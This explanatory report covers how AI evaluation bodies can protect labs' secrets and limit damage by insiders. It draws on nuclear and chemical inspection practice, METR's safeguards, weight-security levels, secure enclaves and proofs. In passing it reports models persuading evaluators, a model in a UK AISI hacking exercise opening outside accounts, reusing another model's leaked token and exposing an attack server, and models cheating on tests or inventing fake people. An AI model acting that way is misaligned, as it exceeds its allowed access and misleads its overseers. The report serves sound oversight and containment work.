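METR's use of labs' models to analyse data for its November assessment may have been the only practical choice, because few labs would let an evaluator send their secrets to a competitor's model. An evaluator could instead use a model that the inspected lab did not make by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on a computer inside the lab. The best open models are some months behind the leading ones, so they may miss things that a better tool would catch. Using both kinds of model and examining the cases where they disagree would take more computing time but expose more errors.

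Evaluators can also test a tool by planting known problems in the records:

chance that the tool finds every planted problem = (1 − share it misses)^(number planted)

A tool that misses 10 per cent of problems has about a 4 per cent chance of finding all 30 that an evaluator has planted. If a tool finds all 30, the evaluator can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 10 per cent of problems of that kind. Real misconduct may be harder to spot than anything the evaluator thought to plant, especially if it comes with a persuasive excuse, so some of the planted problems should come with persuasive excuses too.

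Evaluators could ask models for brief replies that link each claim to a record the evaluator can open. But limiting length and speed in the 2026 experiments cut the model's effect by only about 30 per cent, and some technical questions need long answers. Brief replies are most useful when a model is defending its own conduct, and the evaluator can ask for details separately.

General warnings that AI can be persuasive may do little to protect evaluators, if training against phishing, or fraudulent email, is a guide. Grant Ho and colleagues followed about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system through eight months of simulated phishing. Those who received training were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to fall for it than untrained colleagues.

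Correcting a specific false belief works better. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues had an AI model argue for conspiracy theories, and a later conversation that corrected its claims reversed its effect on people's beliefs. An evaluator could get that correction from a colleague assigned to argue against the model's explanation. This has to happen before anyone signs the report, because a published finding will remain after the evaluator's belief in it fades.

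## How can an inspectorate limit the damage one inspector can do?

An inspectorate can arrange its work so that any one inspector learns little, can take little away and is noticed quickly if something goes wrong. These limits still work when vetting has failed, because nobody needs to know in advance which inspector is untrustworthy. They also reduce the harm from honest mistakes. However, they can also keep an honest inspector from finding what a lab wants to hide.

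### Who may read what

The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates begin by limiting the information they collect. The IAEA may ask a state for only the minimum it needs. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, the state can have inspectors study it on site. According to IAEA guidance for national authorities, the papers then stay in the country, normally at the plant and under the agency's seal. An inspector may remember the design but has no copy to lose while traveling.

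For secrets that do reach headquarters, the IAEA's model Additional Protocol requires rules on handling, staff employment and suspected breaches, which the agency's Board must approve and periodically review. According to its report on safeguards in 2018 (IAEA 2019), the agency improved the software that controls access to safeguards files, tested staff with fake phishing emails and added a lesson on security in the field to the inspectors' introductory course. Outsiders can't tell whether these measures failed to protect the documents that Iran obtained or came too late to help.

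The OPCW's policy, as adopted in OPCW (2017), sorts confidential information into three levels by how much harm a leak would do.

| Level | Harm if it leaks | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state or a company | General reports on inspections, routine letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection plans and reports, unpublished production methods |
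| Highly protected | Serious damage | Samples and test results, site photographs, customer lists |

Inspection plans are only in the middle level. An AI inspectorate should probably put its test plans in the top level, because a plan loses most of its value once the inspected lab has read it.

OPCW staff, whatever their seniority, need a reason connected with their job to read confidential files, and they need written authorisation case by case to read the most confidential ones. The organisation records who opened a file and when, and it replaces the names of facilities with codes. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, plans and photographs that inspectors need for only one site can be kept locked up there. Inspectors may not write down secrets they come across by accident if these have no bearing on the treaty.

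The OPCW treats any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, regardless of intent or harm. Staff also violate the rules if they handle a secret so carelessly that it could easily have leaked. The Director-General must investigate if there is good reason to suspect either, or if a member state alleges a breach. Once there is a case to answer, the Director-General can suspend the employee or cut off their access during the inquiry. The final report covers whether the person acted deliberately, how much damage followed and whether anyone profited. If the inquiry clears someone, the report must state this.

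These rules did not prevent the Douma leak or reveal who was behind it. An access log narrows the search only if few people had a reason to open the file. An inspectorate can learn more by giving each reader a slightly different copy. If a document has ten places where either of two wordings would work, it can have 1,024 versions (2^10), so a leaked copy points to one reader. A leaker can defeat this by paraphrasing the document, and two leakers can defeat it by comparing their copies.

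### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances the treaty controls. The state can also ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings and enter only those.

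If the state refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the thing is unrelated to the suspected violation. The state might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The nuclear rules are similar, and the IAEA guidance gives the example of a route through a building that avoids dangerous areas but still lets inspectors understand what the building is for.

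The convention's list is meant for challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice. No state demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, so experience with these techniques comes mostly from exercises.

Letting inspectors choose a sample could work well at an AI lab. Suppose a lab has records of 50 training runs, five of which show a problem, and an inspector may read any ten.

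chance of missing all five = (45 ÷ 50) × (44 ÷ 49) × … × (36 ÷ 41) ≈ 31 per cent

The evaluator has a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one problem by seeing a fifth of the records, but the chance could be zero if the lab chose which ten records the evaluator saw.

### How an information barrier gives a yes or no

Inspectors who verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads have a harder problem. They want to know whether a sealed container really holds a weapon's plutonium, but a full measurement could reveal how the weapon is made. An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007, according to Mykkeltveit (2012). It works in five steps:

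1. The host country brings the object in a closed container.
2. A detector beside the container records the gamma rays that come through it. Their energies form a pattern that includes secret information.
3. Electronics in a closed control unit pick out the rays from two forms of plutonium, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, and calculate the ratio between them.
4. The unit compares the ratio with a threshold that both countries agreed in advance.
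5. A green light comes on if the ratio is above the threshold and a red light if it isn't. The inspector sees nothing else.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* describes the later version of the device, which is where the ratio test comes from. The test is useful because weapons plutonium usually contains less than 7 per cent plutonium-240, or at least 13 atoms of plutonium-239 for each atom of plutonium-240. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors has a much lower ratio.

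The two countries tested their methods in exercises between invented states, summarised in a presentation published by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA (2016). Norway played "Torland", which had nuclear weapons, and Britain played "Luvania", which had none. Reversing their real roles kept actual weapons secrets out of the exercise. Luvania's inspectors visited in 2008 to get to know the site. They returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantling of a mock weapon, which was also the barrier's first field test, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). In 2010 Britain played the nuclear state, and the two countries looked more closely at how safety and security rules affect verification.

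Hoibraten (2011) explains that each country had built one prototype from the shared design. In the exercise, a radioactive cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. Cobalt-60 is much easier to recognise, so the exercise tested the procedure more than the device's ability to identify a real weapon.

Both sides have to trust the device. The host fears that it secretly stores or transmits the full measurement, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green for anything. It helps if the two sides design the device together and test it on harmless sources for which everyone knows the correct result.

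Random selection can help too. Suppose the host supplies ten identical units, and the inspectors pick one to measure the weapon and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one unit, the inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding it, and if it has rigged two or more, they are certain to find at least one. The host can keep the unit used for the measurement, because it may hold traces of the secret. This method fails if the flaw is in a component that neither side knows how to check.

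A green light shows only that the container holds plutonium of a certain kind, and the host could have put in plutonium that never came from a warhead. Mykkeltveit therefore describes the barrier as one of several tools used together to track an object through the whole process. Even good equipment can't make up for distrust between the people involved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily confidence in the process could break down.

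### Two-person rules

A two-person rule requires two people for any act that could do serious harm, each able to recognise and stop a wrong move by the other. American nuclear forces have used such rules for decades, though the rules have several known weaknesses.

Habit can weaken a safeguard that depends on several people making checks. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing the missiles carried no warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. Several teams should have checked the missiles, but people skipped the checks and relied on one another.

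An organisation may also announce a rule and not apply it. The National Security Agency said in 2013 that it would require two people for sensitive work by system administrators, after its contractor Edward Snowden copied a huge number of secret files. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not fully applied two-person controls in its data centres.

Both inspectors in a pair can be corrupt, or a gang can coerce both, as happened at Northern Bank. Suppose an inspectorate has 200 employees, two of whom are spies. If managers assign pairs at random, the chance that a given pair consists of the two spies is 1 in 19,900, but if staff choose their own partners, the spies can choose each other. Friends can also collude, as the case of Brian Sweet, Cynthia Holder and Jeffrey Wada showed at the audit regulator.

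Under a two-person rule, the second person must understand the work, because an office manager who watches an engineer type commands won't know when to object. AI evaluators with that understanding are scarce, so a small organisation should save the rule for its riskiest steps, such as copying files out of a lab, retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and connecting a test network to the internet.

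### How METR protects labs' secrets

METR has published an unusually detailed description of its safeguards as of 17 February 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted end, only the researchers working on an evaluation may know which lab made an unreleased model, what the model can do and when the tests will take place. They refer to the model by an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Nobody else at METR can query the model or read its answers, and the team works on a private copy of the testing software.

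Much of the policy concerns conversation. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in a one-to-one mock session. METR also warns them about less obvious slips, such as a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Denying that METR has access to one model can help a listener work out which model it does have, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Staff log slips and near misses and review what went wrong. METR also recognises people who handle secrets carefully and encourages staff to flag possible lapses, which should make it easier to admit a mistake.

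METR's technical controls resemble those of a careful technology company. Staff can reach most services only from approved devices with a phishing-resistant login, and METR's computers run only approved programs. Activity logs go to a central system that checks for signs of stolen accounts or unusual access to data. The system escalates any alert left unresolved after 12 hours.

METR uses a commercial service to run background and reference checks on recruits. These checks are far less thorough than a government clearance, so METR has to rely more on its silos. The silos may have helped in March 2026, when an attacker stole the key of a researcher who had no access to sensitive data. But the theft began on a personal server that these controls did not cover.

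METR also has a SOC 2 Type I report, a common kind of security audit. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), the audit firm Insight Assurance concludes that the security controls on METR's main testing platform were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. A Type I report assesses the design on one date, so finding out whether the controls worked over a period of months requires a Type II report.

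The auditors also did not examine Amazon's controls, although Amazon hosts the platform, or the environments where METR's developers experiment. They signed the report in December 2025, about ten months before METR's staff moved into Anthropic. A lab should therefore treat the report as evidence that METR has a sensible plan, and ask separately how well METR follows it.

In the report, METR allows three days to close a departing employee's accounts, which looks too long. Sweet and Holder took the audit regulator's files before they left, so an inspectorate should reduce access as soon as someone resigns and check what that person has recently opened.

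### How well must a lab protect its weights?

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the attackers a lab should be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations |
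| SL5 | The most capable states, making the theft a top priority |

RAND advised labs to keep few copies of the model weights, give fewer people access to them and restrict the connections through which the weights could be copied out. It thought labs would need government help to reach SL5, the highest of its five security levels.

Later standards include much of this but rarely require the top levels. The stricter standard Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. Its measures included two-person approval for access to weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to plan for insider threats. It also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights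 of unreleased models, though a lab may use equivalent measures instead.

A speed limit is effective because weights are so large:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted speed

If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief with an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second needs a little over two hours to copy them. With a limit of one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, which gives the lab time to notice. The same limit does little to protect test plans or trade secrets, which may fit on one page.

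These measures don't help if an evaluator keeps a copy of the weights somewhere less secure. If a lab at SL3 sends a checkpoint to an evaluator at SL1, that copy is protected only against amateurs. It makes more sense to bring evaluators to the weights, as OpenAI now does.

### When a test reaches the open internet

An evaluator can also do damage through the models under test. In July 2026, Irregular's wrongly configured network and UK AISI's hacking exercise both let models act on real systems. OpenAI later said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, during the UK AISI exercise, opened accounts with outside internet companies and reused a login token that another lab's model had left in public view. By OpenAI's account, the model also put a server containing attack code on the public internet, but the set-up didn't work and there was no sign that anyone had used it.

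UK AISI had told the models which networks they could attack but not how they could use their internet access. The institute considers this a possible cause. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers.

In its August announcement, OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers. The review was to cover:

- which tests count as high risk
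- when evaluators may use the internet or switch off safeguards
- how they isolate test networks and handle passwords
- when they must stop a test
- how quickly they must report an accident

OpenAI set no final requirements in that announcement, and no lab seems to have published a detailed set since. Irregular paused the affected tests and began writing a guide to containing models safely.

Some precautions would cost almost nothing. Evaluators could give fictional targets addresses ending in ".test", which internet authorities have permanently reserved so that no real website can use them. Before each run, a second evaluator could try to reach the internet from inside the test network, and the test would start only if the connection failed. When a test needs the internet, software outside the model's control could allow only listed sites and stop the run if the model tries to reach any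 other. Labs should also require evaluators to report an accident within a day, because the developer may be running the same model elsewhere.

### Can an inspector check a model without holding it?

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. It can do for AI roughly what an information barrier does for warheads. The lab and the evaluator agree on a test program. The chip loads the program and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signature, and if it is correct, the lab sends the key that unlocks its weights and the evaluator sends the key that unlocks the test questions. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only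 the agreed result.

An evaluation can be set up so that the evaluator never holds the model's weights and the lab never sees the questions, which would prevent a leak like the one to KPMG. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI, using GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one. The pilot showed that the steps work together, but not that they would work for a frontier model spread across many chips.

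In a 2024 test by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language model queries by less than 7 per cent. But engineers still have to adapt the test software, and someone has to check every line of it, because malicious code could leak the weights through the test results.

The larger problem is physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves. That person could then use the keys to fake the evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in protected mode. A lab has physical access to its own servers, so an evaluator who suspects the lab of cheating would want the machine in a room that both sides guard.

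Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer without anyone having to trust a chip. The lab first publishes a fingerprint of its weights, which commits it to one exact model. When the model answers a question, the lab's computers also produce a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can check the proof to confirm that those weights produced that answer, but it reveals nothing else about them. An evaluator could use such proofs to confirm that the model a lab released is the one it submitted for testing, a question that arose over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

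These proofs take a lot of computing time to produce. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, one machine would need about ten days to prove 1,000 answers, and frontier models are far larger. Later systems are faster, but checking a small random sample of answers is still more realistic than checking all of them.

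| Method | What the inspector learns | What the inspector has to trust | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own interface | Answers, and any internals the lab shows | The lab | Very low |
| Secure enclave | The result of an agreed test on the locked weights | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | Under 7 per cent in the H100 test |
| Cryptographic proof | That the committed weights gave a particular answer | The mathematics and the software | Minutes per answer, even for a mid-sized model |

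None of these methods can show that the lab has no other, more dangerous model somewhere else.

### Do tight limits let a lab hide what matters?

Limiting inspectors' access can also help the inspected party hide evidence. In June 1996 UNSCOM, the inspectorate for Iraq, agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive, which at first let in only a few inspectors. In September 1997, inspectors waiting to enter one such site filmed Iraqis moving files, burning documents and dumping the ash in a river. A lab could likewise call an embarrassing record a trade secret to keep inspectors from seeing it.

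For chemical weapons inspections, OPCW policy forbids a state to use confidentiality to conceal a violation. For nuclear inspections, under the IAEA's model text, managed access must not stop inspectors from doing what is needed to give credible assurance. An AI evaluator's contract could include both rules. But if an evaluator and a lab disagree over whether a record is relevant, there is no equivalent of the IAEA's Board to put pressure on the lab.

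Restricting what evaluators can take away harms an inspection much less than restricting what they can see. Evaluators can read thousands of pages on a lab's own laptop without being able to copy them, and nobody can memorise model weights. A lab has a better case for hiding training methods that a visitor could remember and repeat in one sentence. It could show the evaluator a random sample of these, or let one agreed person see them.

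Devices that give only a yes or no have a more basic weakness, because they can be used only to check for things someone thought to test. If UK AISI had run its hacking exercise behind a barrier that displayed only a score, nobody would have seen the fake people Mythos 5 invented. Enclaves and proofs are therefore best for repeating established tests, but people must be able to read the records to look for unexpected behaviour.

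When a lab refuses access, the evaluator should record the request, the lab's reason and any substitute it offered. The report should list the point as unchecked, because counting a refusal as a pass would give labs a reason to refuse.

Secrecy within an inspectorate can also hide problems. The 9/11 Commission criticised American agencies for keeping information in separate compartments, which prevented anyone from putting the clues together. One METR team might see a model cheat on a test while another sees the same model mislead its users, and neither would know there was a pattern. At least two people should therefore see all the evidence about each model. They could do more damage than anyone else in the inspectorate, so they need the strictest vetting and the closest monitoring.
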